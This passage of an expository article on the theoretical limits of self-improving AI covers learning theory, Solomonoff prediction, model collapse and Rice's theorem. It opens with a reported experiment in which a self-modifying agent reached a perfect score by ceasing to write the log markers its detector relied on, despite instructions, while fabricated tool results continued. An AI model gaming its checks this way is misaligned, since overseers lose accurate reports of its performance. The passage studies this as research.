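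Zhang and colleagues found a clear case in a separate run of the Darwin Gödel Machine. With very long inputs, the language model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its result instead of using the tool, and the researchers wanted the system to correct this. Their code put markers in the log at each real tool call, and a detection program searched the model's text for imitations of those markers. Agents could score up to 2.0.

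One agent scored 1.67 by legitimate means, such as removing imaginary tool calls from the model's output. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had stopped writing the markers to the log, despite instructions not to change them. The detection program therefore found no imitations, although the model continued to invent tool results. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detection program from the agent during self-modification, and they saw more gaming when they left it visible. Hiding it did not prevent gaming here because the score also depended on markers in code that the agent could edit.

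## Learning a goal from examples

Every search described so far needs a checker or a score that somebody has to write. If the goal is too long to write down, a designer can instead label example outcomes as "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The system then has to learn a rule that sorts new outcomes the same way, and this rule can act as the checker. Learning theory shows that the number of examples needed is manageable even for a very long goal. However, learning the rule may take too much computation, and the rule will usually contain some errors.

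### The PAC guarantee

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, asked what a machine can learn in a reasonable number of steps without explicit programming. His work led to the PAC guarantee, which Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, defines as follows. An unknown probability distribution D produces outcomes independently of one another. An unknown target rule f labels each outcome x as 1 or 0, and f belongs to a class C that is fixed in advance. After seeing m labelled outcomes, the learner outputs a hypothesis h. The error of h is the probability that h(x) ≠ f(x) for a new outcome x from the same distribution D. The learner has a PAC guarantee if, for every f in C, every D, and all ε and δ between 0 and 1,

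Pr[error(h) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

The number m may depend on ε and δ but not on f or D. Both ε and δ are necessary. An outcome that occurs once in a billion draws will probably not appear among the examples, so the learner has no evidence about its label. And with very bad luck, all m examples could be the same outcome.

A short proof gives the number of examples for a finite class H that contains the target. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, present it for any learner that outputs a hypothesis consistent with all the examples. A hypothesis with an error above ε agrees with one random example with probability less than 1 − ε. It agrees with all m of them with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such hypotheses, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H| × e^(−εm). This is no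 more than δ if

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

There are at most 2^n hypotheses of n bits, so for them the bound becomes

m ≥ (n ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Suppose the goal takes a million bits to describe, and we want an error of at most 1% with a failure probability of one in a million. The numerator is 693,147 + 14, so about 69 million examples are enough. One person labeling an outcome every ten seconds during working hours would need about 96 years, so a hundred people could finish in a year.

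The number of examples grows linearly with the description length, at about 69 examples per bit for a 1% error. Greater confidence requires few extra examples. Reducing δ from one in a million to one in a trillion adds fewer than 1,400. However, reducing the error ε by a factor of ten requires ten times as many examples. If the system already contains a good model of human judgement, the hypotheses can be short programs that use this model. A goal that takes 1,000 bits to describe given the model needs about 71,000 examples.

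### Short hypotheses and capacity

The designer doesn't have to fix the length in advance. If every description marks its own end, the same argument covers all lengths at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis of L bits that fits all m examples has an error of at most

(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

A million-bit rule that fits 100 million examples therefore has an error below 0.7%. A lookup table that stores all 100 million labels also fits the examples, but the bound on its error is 69%, which is higher than the 50% error of random guessing.

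A learner therefore needs to compress the labels. *On the Kolmogorov Complexity of Binary Classifiers* (2022) defines an "Occam algorithm" as one that, given m examples of at most n bits each, produces a consistent hypothesis of at most (n × s)^α × m^β bits, where s is the size of the target, α ≥ 0 and β < 1. Because β is below 1, the hypothesis grows more slowly than the data, and the error bound becomes as small as we like with enough examples. *Sharpening Occam's Razor* proves a version that uses the Kolmogorov complexity of the hypothesis instead of its length.

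*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) suggests that the theorem comes close to a mathematical justification of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. But the proof works equally well for any other set of 2^n hypotheses chosen before seeing the data. The theorem covers short hypotheses because there are few of them, and it gives no reason to expect the true goal to be short.

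Counting hypotheses can also greatly overstate the data needed. Suppose an alarm gives each of 1,000 switches a weight and sounds when the weights of the raised switches add up to more than a threshold. There may be as many as 2^1,000,000 different rules of this kind, so counting them gives 69 million examples again. But the rules closely resemble one another. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this by the largest number of outcomes that the class can label in every possible way. For these alarms it is at most 1,001. With a VC dimension of d, Blumer and colleagues show that

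max( (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) )

examples are enough, which is 8.3 million in this case. They also prove that a class with an infinite VC dimension has no PAC learner, whatever its computing power.

### Finding a hypothesis that fits

The proof assumes that the learner can find a consistent hypothesis. Checking every million-bit hypothesis could take 2^1,000,000 tries, so a practical learner has to use the structure of the class.

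For some classes this is easy. Suppose an alarm with 40 switches sounds exactly when certain switches are up and certain others are down. The learner starts with a list of all 80 possible conditions ("switch 1 is up", "switch 1 is down" and so on). Each time the alarm sounds, the learner deletes the conditions that did not hold. It never deletes a condition the alarm requires, so the remaining list fits all the examples. There are 3^40, or about 10^19, rules of this kind, but fewer than 6,000 examples are enough for an error of 1% with δ at one in a million, and a computer can process them almost instantly.

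Small circuits are much harder to learn. Michael Kearns and Valiant connected this problem to cryptography. In RSA encryption, anyone can encrypt messages with a public key, but only the owner of the private key can decrypt them. An attacker can therefore produce any number of labelled examples by encrypting random messages and labelling each with the last bit of the original. A small circuit with the private key built in computes this label from the encrypted message. The key and the decryption procedure might take 10,000 bits to describe, so about 700,000 examples would be enough to determine the rule with at most 1% error. But an efficient learner that found such a rule would break the encryption.

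*Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's* (2014) lists several classes that are hard to learn under assumptions of this kind, including finite automata and formulas built from AND, OR and NOT. The result for formulas holds if at least one of three problems is intractable: inverting RSA, factoring certain large numbers, or recognising squares modulo a number with unknown factors. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) states that, under the same assumption, no efficient learner can predict such formulas even slightly better than chance, even if it can choose its own test cases. A large quantum computer could solve all three problems. But intersections of many linear rules are hard to learn if finding short vectors in lattices is hard, and nobody knows a fast quantum method for that problem.

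Wrong labels can also make an easy class hard to learn. The parity alarms respond to an odd number of raised switches in a hidden subset, and solving one set of linear equations is no longer enough to find that subset when some labels are wrong. Suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong at random. With 40 switches, a set of 40 examples contains no errors about 1.5% of the time, so the learner can solve the equations for many different sets until one solution fits most of the data. With 1,000 switches, the chance that a set of 1,000 examples contains no errors is about 10^(−46). A few thousand examples still contain enough information to identify the subset, but according to Servedio the best known algorithm takes 2^(O(n/log n)) steps for n switches.

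These results describe the worst case for whole classes of rules. Unlike ciphers, human goals were not designed to be hard to infer. Neural networks also learn many rules that no theorem shows to be easy. The theory therefore doesn't rule out learning human goals, but a short description or a large data set doesn't guarantee that it is feasible.

### Learning with queries

A learner can often do better if it can ask for the labels of cases it constructs. Suppose an alarm has 1,000 switches but depends on only ten of them. From random examples alone, no known method that works for every distribution is faster than trying all sets of ten, which takes roughly 10^30 steps. With queries, the learner starts with one setting that sounds the alarm and one that doesn't. It changes the first to match the second on half of the switches where they differ, then asks whether the new setting sounds the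 alarm. Either way, the new setting and one of the original two give different results and differ on about half as many switches. After about ten queries, the two settings differ on a single switch, which must be one the alarm depends on.

Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm learns finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. Suppose a machine has two buttons, a and b, and its lamp is on when the number of presses of a is a multiple of three. The learner can reset the machine, press any sequence of buttons and look at the lamp. It can also propose a complete description of the machine and receive a counterexample if the description is wrong.

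The algorithm assigns two sequences to different states if it finds a continuation that leaves the lamp on after one and off after the other. At first it checks only whether the lamp is on right after each sequence. The lamp is on before any presses, off after a and still off after aa, so the algorithm proposes a machine with two states, whose lamp goes off at the first press of a and stays off. The sequence aaa is a counterexample, because the lamp comes on again. One more press of a leaves the lamp off after a but turns it on after aa, so these two sequences lead to different states. The next proposal has three states and is correct.

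Each counterexample reveals at least one new state, so learning a machine with s states takes at most s proposals. The total time is at most polynomial in s and the length of the longest counterexample. An efficient algorithm for learning automata without queries would break certain ciphers.

In practice, nobody can say whether a proposed description of human values is exactly right, but people can test it on random labelled examples. If it agrees with all of ln(1/δ)/ε such examples, then either its error is at most ε or an event of probability at most δ has occurred. This gives a PAC guarantee instead of an exact one. People also have to label the cases that the learner constructs, which may be so strange that their judgements are unreliable.

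The choice of queries matters more than their number. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, gives an example that amounts to an alarm with three switches, where the alarm's response depends on whether an odd or even number of switches in a hidden subset are raised. The learner raises switches 1 and 2, then 1 and 3, then 2 and 3. The third reply always follows from the first two, and two subsets can still fit all three replies, such as switches 1 and 2 together or switch 3 alone. Raising switch 1 alone shows which of the two is correct.

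Lu also compared ways to decide when to stop in problems of this type with 8 to 16 inputs, where some directions appeared in only 1% of examples. A statistical test with a 2% error limit let the learner stop in 91% of 600 trials, with an average error of about 0.3%. A learner that waited until random examples had determined the rule for every input stopped before reaching the limit on examples in only 5% of trials. A learner that chose its queries from a suitable list always found the exact rule with one query per input. Such a list is easy to write for this problem, but Lu proves that no program can produce one for every family of rules.

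### When the assumptions fail

The PAC guarantee covers only outcomes from the distribution that produced the examples. If no outcome is more than k times as common in use as it was in training, the error in use is at most kε. But if use concentrates on outcomes that were rare in training, a rule with 1% error on the training distribution can be wrong every time. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) therefore assumes a fixed distribution and independent training and validation data. A self-improving system can easily violate this assumption, because its changes affect which outcomes it produces.

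Searching for an outcome that a learned checker accepts can return a bad one even if the distribution stays the same. Suppose one outcome in a million is good and the checker has an error of 1%. Under the guarantee, all of this error could come from accepting bad outcomes. Among a million random candidates, the checker would then accept about 10,000 bad ones and the single good one, so a search that stops at the first accepted candidate would almost always return a bad one. A checker that rejects everything would have an error of only one in a million. To ensure that at least nine in ten accepted outcomes are good, the error ε has to be about 10^(−7), and learning a million-bit goal then takes about seven trillion examples. Training on examples in which good outcomes are more common would reduce this number, if the designer had a way to find them.

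Many learners tolerate random label errors at any rate below one half, though they need more data and time as the rate approaches one half. Deliberate corruption is much more harmful. Servedio reports a result by Kearns and Ming Li that, for nearly all classes, no learner can guarantee an error below ε if an adversary controls more than a fraction 2ε/(1 + 2ε) of the examples. For a 1% error, this limit is about 2%.

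Consistent mistakes are harder to notice. If supervisors always approve a certain kind of harmful outcome, the target f is whatever the supervisors approve, and the learner can fully meet its guarantee while approving those outcomes too. More examples from the same supervisors only make the learner better at predicting their mistakes.

The class may also fail to contain the goal. "Agnostic" learning allows for this by promising only that the error is at most OPT + ε, where OPT is the error of the best hypothesis in the class. Since no hypothesis may fit all the examples, the learner has to compare error rates, which takes more data. A standard bound is

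m ≥ 2 (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / ε²,

or about 14 billion examples for the million-bit goal. Computing is harder too. For example, if noisy parity is intractable, no efficient learner can match the best linear rule in every case. A larger class may reduce OPT but needs more data, and Wang and colleagues show that a learner that enlarges its own class without limit can lose the guarantee entirely.

### Ruling out rare failures

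For some goals, an error of 1% is far too high. Suppose a designer wants evidence that a system fails in fewer than one in a million uses. If the failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of N trials without a failure is

(1 − p)^N ≤ e^(−pN).

For 95% confidence that the failure rate p is below one in a million, the chance of seeing no failures in N trials must be at most 5% whenever p is one in a million or more. At p equal to one in a million, that requires N ≥ ln(20)/p, or about 3 million failure-free trials. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million trials, including the failed one. At one trial per second, 3 million trials take 35 days. A rate of one in a billion would require about 3 billion failure-free trials, which would take 95 years.

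In general, a better learner would still need about this many examples. Blumer and colleagues consider two possible goals that differ on only one outcome, which has probability ε. Until this outcome appears among the examples, no learner can tell which goal is right. Any learner therefore needs at least ((1 − ε)/ε) × ln(1/δ) examples, which is again about 3 million for these figures.

Testing takes far fewer trials if the designer knows where failures can occur. If all failures happen in situations that make up 0.1% of use, an overall failure rate of one in a million means a rate of one in a thousand in those situations, so 3,000 trials of those situations are enough. But the designer needs some other reason to believe the remaining 99.9% is safe. Testing also has to start again after each change the system makes to itself, because the earlier trials tested a different program.

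### Solomonoff prediction

Solomonoff devised a prediction method that doesn't require independent examples or a limit on hypothesis length. It uses a universal computer that reads random bits as its program. The prior probability of a sequence is the chance that the computer's output begins with that sequence, so short programs contribute more than long ones. To predict the next bit, the method compares the probabilities of the sequence followed by 1 and the sequence followed by 0.

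Let P be the actual source of the sequence, which may itself be random, and suppose a program can compute its probabilities. At each step, we take the difference between the predicted and the true probability that the next bit is 1, and square it. The expected sum of these squares over the whole sequence is less than

K(P) × ln √2, or about 0.35 × K(P),

however long the sequence is. Solomonoff contrasts this with conventional statistical methods, whose total error grows with the logarithm of the number of observations.

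The sum is finite because of the prior. The source P has a weight of at least about 2^(−K(P)) in the mixture of all programs, so the mixture gives every sequence at least this fraction of the probability that P gives it. The total expected loss from using the mixture instead of P is therefore at most K(P) bits. An error of size e adds at least 2e² to this loss, measured in natural logarithms, so the expected squared errors sum to at most K(P) × (ln 2)/2.

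For a source with a million-bit description, the total is below 347,000, so on average the method is wrong by one half or more on at most about 1.4 million predictions, even in an endless sequence. But the bound doesn't determine when these errors will occur. A long run of good predictions may end when the source reaches a part of its program that has not yet affected the data.

No program can carry out this method exactly. For any computable predictor, a program only a few lines longer can generate a sequence by always outputting the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. The predictor's error on this sequence is at least one half at every step, so its total error grows without limit. Any predictor that succeeds on every computable source is therefore uncomputable. Designers can still build predictors that succeed on many sources, but proving that a particular one is strong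 raises other difficulties.

### Learning in the limit

Programs can approximate Solomonoff's probabilities ever more closely, but they can't compute how large the remaining error is. In 1965, Gold and the philosopher Hilary Putnam separately studied which questions a program can settle in the limit, the guarantee already described for language learning. For each question x, the program outputs a guess g(x, t) at every time t. The guess may change only finitely many times, and the final guess must be correct.

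The halting problem becomes solvable in this sense. To find out whether a program halts, we run it and guess "no" until it halts, then "yes" forever. If it halts, the guess changes once and is right from then on. If it never halts, the guess is right from the start. But while the program is still running, we can't tell whether "no" is final.

For example, a program can search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, states that there is none. Computers have checked every even number up to 4 × 10^18 without finding one, so the current guess is that the search never halts. This guess may have been right since the first step, but the search could still halt at the next number.

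A learner can find a goal in the same way. It goes through a list of all hypotheses in a class, each of which must give an answer for every outcome, and always names the first one that fits all the examples so far. If every outcome eventually appears with a correct label, each wrong hypothesis listed before the right one will eventually contradict an example. The learner then settles on the right hypothesis and never changes it. Unlike a PAC learner's, this final hypothesis has no errors, but the learner may first have to eliminate up to 2^n − 1 wrong n-bit hypotheses, and the examples that eliminate them may come arbitrarily late.

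The questions that programs can settle in the limit are exactly those that a program could answer with access to a halting oracle, the device that Chaitin's model assumes. Suppose the guesses g(x, t) settle. A program that looks for another change after time t halts if and only if there is one, so we can ask the oracle about later and later times until it answers that no change remains. Conversely, if a program answers x by consulting the oracle, we can run it with our current guesses in place of the oracle's answers. It consults the oracle only finitely many times, so eventually all these guesses are right and its answer stops changing.

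The class includes the problems of finding the exact value of K(x) and determining whether a given statement has a proof in a fixed formal system. *Analysis of Algorithms and Partial Algorithms* (MacFie, 2016) places both, along with Solomonoff prediction, at the same level as the halting problem. The class does not include the problem of determining whether a program halts on every input. If we guessed "no" while the program ran on each input and "yes" briefly whenever it finished one, our guesses would never stop changing for a program that always halts.

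No program can also signal, in general, when the guesses have settled. If a program could always output a time after which the guess no longer changes, we could apply it to the guesses about halting, wait until that time and read off the answer. This would solve the halting problem, so no such program exists, even for guesses that change at most once. A designer might instead stop when the guess has been stable for a while. Lu tried a rule of this kind on the alarm-like problems, with the rarer directions now in 10% of examples, and it stopped with an error above the 2% limit in 193 of 600 trials.

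## Whether a closed system can improve itself

Most of the methods described so far rely on outside information, such as labels or test scores. A closed system starts with a fixed program and fixed data and receives nothing more. No program can print another whose shortest description is much longer than its own. Critics conclude from this limit that a closed system cannot write a better successor, but that doesn't follow.

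Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reports that sceptics called the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". They pointed to decades of learning programs that had stalled at a low level, such as Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko. Hall's best counterexample is the scientific community, which has no apparent upper limit on what it can learn. But science constantly takes in new measurements, so it isn't a closed system.

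### The description-length argument

*Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney, 2008) lists several arguments against recursive self-improvement (RSI). One is that a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. Peter de Blanc refuted this strict version in the same mailing-list discussion, using the example of a machine that prints a copy of itself with the model number raised by one. Its descendants are all different, and only finitely many machines have a description no longer than the first machine's, so eventually a machine within that limit must print one that exceeds it.

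McCabe (2008), in *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*, accepts the counterexample and cites the correct theorem, which allows a small increase. Suppose a program p runs without input and prints a series of successors. To describe successor number n, written q_n, we can give the shortest description of p, the number n, and a fixed routine that runs p until the nth successor appears. Therefore

K(q_n) ≤ K(p) + K(n) + c,

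where c is the length of the routine. The same bound holds if each successor writes the next, because the routine can run the whole chain.

The term K(n) is the number of bits needed to specify the round at which to stop. It is at most about log₂(n), plus a few bits to mark the end of the number. If p has a million bits, a billion rounds of self-improvement can add only about 40 bits plus the constant.

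Mahoney later applied this reasoning to a formal model of self-improving programs, summarised in Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*. In the model, a goal is a function that gives every whole number a score. A program has this goal if a longer time limit never lowers the score of its output and eventually raises it. A successor counts as an improvement if it has the same goal, scores higher than its predecessor at some time limit, and meets a further condition on how the two compare at longer time limits. In a self-improving sequence, each program prints the next, and each is an improvement on the one before. Mahoney proves that the complexity of the nth program is O(log n), which matches the inequality above because the first program is fixed.

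Yampolskiy infers that a closed system could gain very little knowledge in practice. But the bound doesn't limit the score. Let G(x) = x, so that larger numbers score higher, and let program n print n × t when its time limit is t. Each program writes its successor by raising n by one. After a billion rounds, the program's description is only about 40 bits longer than the first one's, but it scores a billion times as high at any time limit long enough to do the multiplication.

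Both the example and the model's notion of self-improvement are trivial. In a message quoted in *Re: A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008), Mahoney concedes that his definitions do not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from any program whose output would improve with more time. He then proposes to count a process as self-improvement only if all the information it uses was available at the start.

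### Conservation of information

A designer usually cares about information on a particular target, such as the code of a lock or the wishes of a user. Let M be the unknown target and D everything the system has at the start. Let Y be its output after any amount of processing, including coin tosses that are independent of M. The data-processing inequality states that

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D),

where I is the mutual information in bits. Once we know D, the output Y tells us nothing more about M. D and Y together therefore give exactly I(M; D) bits, and Y alone cannot give more than both together.

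If a closed system has no information about the 40-switch lock, its first guess opens the lock with probability 2^(−40), no matter how often it rewrites itself.

The data-processing inequality concerns averages. Levin proved corresponding results for individual strings, using the algorithmic mutual information I(x : y). For any program f that halts on x,

I(f(x) : y) ≤ I(x : y) + K(f) + c.

Anyone who has x can compute f(x) by following K(f) bits of instructions, so the information in f(x) about a target can exceed the information in x by at most K(f) bits plus a constant. The K(f) term is necessary because f might contain the target.

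Randomness can add information only by luck. The probability that coin tosses provide m bits or more about a target fixed in advance is at most 2^(−m), up to a constant factor. If it were higher, running a random program on the coin tosses would print the target more often than the target's description length allows. A gain of 20 bits therefore has a probability of at most about one in a million, and a closed system cannot tell that it has been lucky.

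The choice of when to stop a program can also carry information. A program that counts through all 2^40 settings will eventually print the right code, but the number of the round in which it does so is the code itself. A person who stops the program at that round therefore supplies 40 bits. Likewise, a system is no longer closed if people select the best of many versions it makes of itself.

### Strong play from short rules

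The rules of chess determine which moves are best. Suppose a program containing the rules and a routine that searches every continuation fits into 20,000 bits. With unlimited time, it plays perfectly. A table of the best move in every position would have more than 10^40 entries, but its Kolmogorov complexity is only slightly above 20,000 bits, because the program could print it.

No computer could finish that search, so the system has to start with a weaker method, such as looking a few moves ahead. It can then play against itself, record which positions lead to wins and store the results in a neural network of 800 million bits. By the inequality, the shortest description of this network is only slightly longer than 20,000 bits, provided the system draws its random choices from a generator with a short seed. But the new version plays far better than the original when both have one second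 per move.

This method works in practice. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero started from random play, given only the rules of chess. Within 24 hours of training, it could beat a world-champion chess program. The rules were a reliable checker because, although they were part of the system, its changing strategy could not alter them.

Very long proofs, such as that of the four-colour theorem, can have short descriptions for the same reason. *Complexity and Intelligence* gives a biological example, a program that simulates 10^44 competing organisms and prints the winner. The winner's complexity can barely exceed the program's, however capable the winner is. A few million random changes to the organisms would increase complexity much faster but would probably harm them.

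A newer form of the argument is that intelligence is the ability to predict the world, and that the shortest description of a better predictor must be longer, so no program can write a predictor better than itself. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* replies that a predictor's complexity includes that of its mistakes, and that a bad predictor's mistakes can be very complicated. One commenter compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. The first joins a hundred measured points with straight lines. The second uses a parabola and is both shorter and more accurate.

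The argument would work if the original program were already the shortest one with its level of accuracy, but programs that people write are very unlikely to be. Another commenter points out that the argument is partly valid, since a predictor that eventually succeeds on every sequence up to some high complexity must itself be highly complex. A closed system therefore cannot come to succeed on every sequence, but it can become much better at predicting the ones it meets.

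A program that solves the halting problem for all programs of up to N bits must itself have roughly N bits, but a program with more bits doesn't necessarily solve more cases, since the extra bits could be random. *Complexity and Intelligence* argues that outside observations would rarely help with mathematics. With unlimited memory, a closed system could generate every possible observation of a given length, along with its own reaction to each. If one of those observations would lead it to a proof, it could find that proof without observing anything outside itself. The essay accepts that even a closed system containing a vast simulated civilisation should not be able to find the busy beaver number for machines with 100 states.

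### Which gains need outside information

A closed system can become faster without changing what it computes. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the example of an optimising compiler applied to its own code. The first pass might make the compiler 20% faster and the second 3%, and eventually further passes would change nothing. Other kinds of self-improvement, such as finding new algorithms, could continue for longer.

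It can also work out consequences of what it already has. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, illustrate this with a list of n positions, exactly one of which contains a 1. The full list identifies that position, but a program that has inspected only b entries knows, on average,

log₂(n) − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b)

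bits about it. With 1,024 positions, inspecting half of them gives 5.5 of the ten bits. Further computing provides the rest, although the data never change.

No amount of computing gives a chess program information that is in neither the rules nor its data. It cannot work out, for example, that a particular opponent plays one opening badly, or that its owner would like a child to win sometimes. The same limit applies to learning a human goal. If the goal takes a million bits to describe and the system's data supply 900,000 of them, the system needs at least 100,000 yes-or-no answers from outside to identify the goal exactly in every case.

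Self-improvement can still make better use of those answers. Lu tested this on the alarm-like problems with 12 unknown bits, after changing which inputs were common. A program that revised its own choice of questions had determined the response to 50% of inputs on average during learning, compared with 9% for a program that asked questions in a fixed order. Both programs needed exactly 12 answers to finish. Choosing greedily from the current sample did better than self-revision and required less computing.

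A closed system with a fixed task may also run out of improvements. In a follow-up, *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) imagines chess programs that make modified copies of themselves and keep the winner of each match. Progress ends once they play perfectly. Factoring ever larger numbers would avoid this limit, because the answers remain easy to check. However, nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and Mahoney argues that choosing hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them.

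### Training on a model's own output

Language models can generate unlimited training text for their successors. Zenil and colleagues show why this isn't enough for improvement. Let Q be the probability distribution over texts that the current model produces, and suppose the successor R learns to predict samples from Q. Its expected loss is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R),

where H(Q) is the entropy of Q, which R cannot change, and D measures how far R differs from Q. D is never negative and is zero only if R = Q. With unlimited samples and perfect training, the successor is therefore an exact copy of its predecessor.

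A copy made from a finite sample of a system's outputs is worse than the original on average. Suppose each generation adopts the observed frequencies in N samples from the previous one. If diversity is measured by V, the probability that two random outputs differ, then the expected value of V in the next generation is (1 − 1/N) × V. With 1,000 samples per generation, on average about 37% of the initial diversity remains after 1,000 generations and less than 0.01% after 10,000. An output with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of being absent from the next sample, and it cannot reappear in later generations once it is lost.

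Researchers call this kind of degeneration model collapse. In the best-known experiment, published in *Nature* in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained successive generations of a small language model, each on text generated by the previous one. Later generations were worse at predicting real text and produced more nonsense. When the researchers kept 10% of the original data in each generation, the decline was minor.

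The effect of training successive models on synthetic data depends heavily on whether the earlier data are kept. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied this in linear regression in 2024. If each generation's synthetic data replace the earlier data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the new data are added to the earlier data, including the original real set, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first generation. These results undermine the claim that synthetic data inevitably ruin a model, but accumulating data only limits the damage and provides no new information about the original source.

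Fresh real data can remove the error entirely. In a simple model by Zenil and colleagues, generation t takes a share α_t of its distribution from the real source and the rest from the previous generation. The remaining fraction of the initial error is the product of the factors (1 − α_t). This product goes to zero if the shares add up to infinity, even if the shares shrink toward zero. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, 1% of the error remains after 99 generations. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the error is never removed. The sample sizes also have to grow fast enough to keep random errors small.

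An independent checker can guide self-improvement even if the model generates all its training data. Zenil and colleagues' examples are self-play under fixed rules, proofs verified by a proof checker, and code timed by a trusted benchmark. They argue that open-ended self-improvement is harder because the system may need to improve its own evaluator. If the same model proposes and judges the changes, the score may rise only because its proposals and judgments agree more often.

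The paper's title claims that self-improvement is not near without "symbolic model synthesis". The term covers any system, including a neural network, that builds explicit hypotheses and tests them, and the paper acknowledges that leading developers already combine language models with such methods. The argument is therefore strong against plain self-imitation, but it rules out little of what developers are trying.

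Zenil and colleagues also test whether language models already approximate Solomonoff's predictor. A mixture of predictors that gives one of them a weight of 10% can have a total loss at most log₂(10), or 3.32 bits, above that predictor's. They compared 26 models with a simple predictor that counts frequencies. After 24 symbols, the best model's loss was 4.5 bits above the simple predictor's, and the median model's was 36.5 bits above it. For three models, the gap levelled off at 7 to 13 bits over 256 symbols, which would be consistent with a mixture that gives the simple predictor a smaller weight. For the others, the gap kept growing in at least some cases, so the results count against treating language models in general as universal predictors.

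### The generation–verification gap

A model may be better at recognising right answers than at producing them. Suppose it answers correctly with probability p, and its own check accepts a fraction a of right answers and a fraction b of wrong ones. The accuracy of the accepted answers is then

p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b).

With p = 50%, a = 90% and b = 30%, filtering raises the accuracy to 75%. The gain of 25 percentage points is one measure of the generation–verification gap. A successor trained on the accepted answers could reach 75% without filtering, and a second round would raise this to 90% if the check remained equally good. This violates no law of information, because the model could already judge answers at the start. If a = b, filtering does not change the accuracy.

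The check often becomes less useful because the errors that remain are the ones it misses. Yuda Song and colleagues measured the gap for several families of language models in *Mind the Gap* (2024). The gap grew with training compute, relative to the room for improvement, for at least some ways of checking. But repeated self-improvement levelled off after two or three rounds, and the models gained almost nothing on factual questions, where checking an answer requires the same knowledge as giving it.

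Jie Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that a model can make its answers worse by reviewing them. GPT-4 solved 95.5% of a sample of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, but only 91.5% after reviewing its answers without outside help. When the researchers used the known solutions to stop it from changing right answers, its score rose to 97.5%. Both studies tested models several generations old, so current models may have quite different gaps.

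## Why no automatic test can recognise every improvement

Language models make mistakes when they check their own answers. Replacing those checks with an automatic test cannot eliminate every mistake if the test must classify arbitrary programs by everything they might ever do. The proof is short, and it does not apply when the test covers only what a program does within a time limit.

### Rice's theorem

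Suppose a gate must decide whether a program sorts every list correctly. Given n numbers, the program first checks whether each of the n smallest even numbers greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If so, it prints the sorted list, and otherwise it prints an empty list. This program sorts every list if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so a correct verdict would settle a famous open problem.

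The same construction works if we replace the search for a counterexample with any program *a*. Given *n* numbers, the new program runs *a* for *n* steps, prints an empty list if *a* has halted by then, and otherwise prints the sorted list. It sorts every list if and only if *a* never halts. A gate that classified all such programs correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

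Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that, for any non-trivial property of program behaviour, no program that always halts can correctly tell whether each possible program has it. A property concerns behaviour if two programs that compute the same outputs from the same inputs either both have it or both lack it. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Properties of the code itself, such as being shorter than 1,000 characters, are outside the theorem and often easy to check.

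Rice's theorem rules out a single gate that is right about all programs, but for any particular program, some gate gives the right verdict. Even for the Goldbach program, either a gate that always accepts or one that always rejects is right, although nobody knows which.

### A program that does the opposite

Moser and colleagues prove a similar result for self-improving systems. Their gate receives the current program p and a proposed replacement q, and always halts with a verdict. A program's true score is 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. Even for this simple score, no gate is both sound and complete.

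To prove it, let p be a program that outputs 0, so its true score is 0. Given the input 0, the proposed program q does the following:

1. It runs the gate on the pair (p, q).
2. If the gate accepts q, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects q, it outputs 1.

If the gate accepts q, q scores 0 and is no better than p, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects q, q scores 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is not complete. The gate always halts, so q always produces an output and one of these errors must occur.

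The first step requires q to have its own code, which it can get without circularity by reconstructing its text while running. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that we can write such a q for any gate.

The proof works for any true score that depends only on a program's outputs, provided that some program scores higher than another. For sorting, let p print an empty list for every input. Then q also prints empty lists if the gate accepts it, and sorts every list correctly if the gate rejects it.

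Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's, because once p is fixed, being better than p is a non-trivial property of behaviour. Their proof adds a specific program that defeats the gate, which they regard as the formal counterpart of gaming an evaluator. But real cases can be much simpler. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that stopped writing log markers did not need to predict any verdict, because its score had an ordinary loophole.

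A person who knows that the gate is sound can work out that q is an improvement. The gate cannot have accepted q, since q would then output 0. It must therefore have rejected q, so q outputs 1. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) proves related results for program verification, planning and determining whether one point in a network can be reached from another. It calls a system safe if it never makes a false claim, and trusted if people assume that it is safe. Any safe and trusted system fails on some tasks that a human can easily and provably solve. The paper notes that these are strict mathematical definitions and real deployments may rely on more practical ones.

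### Searching for one improvement

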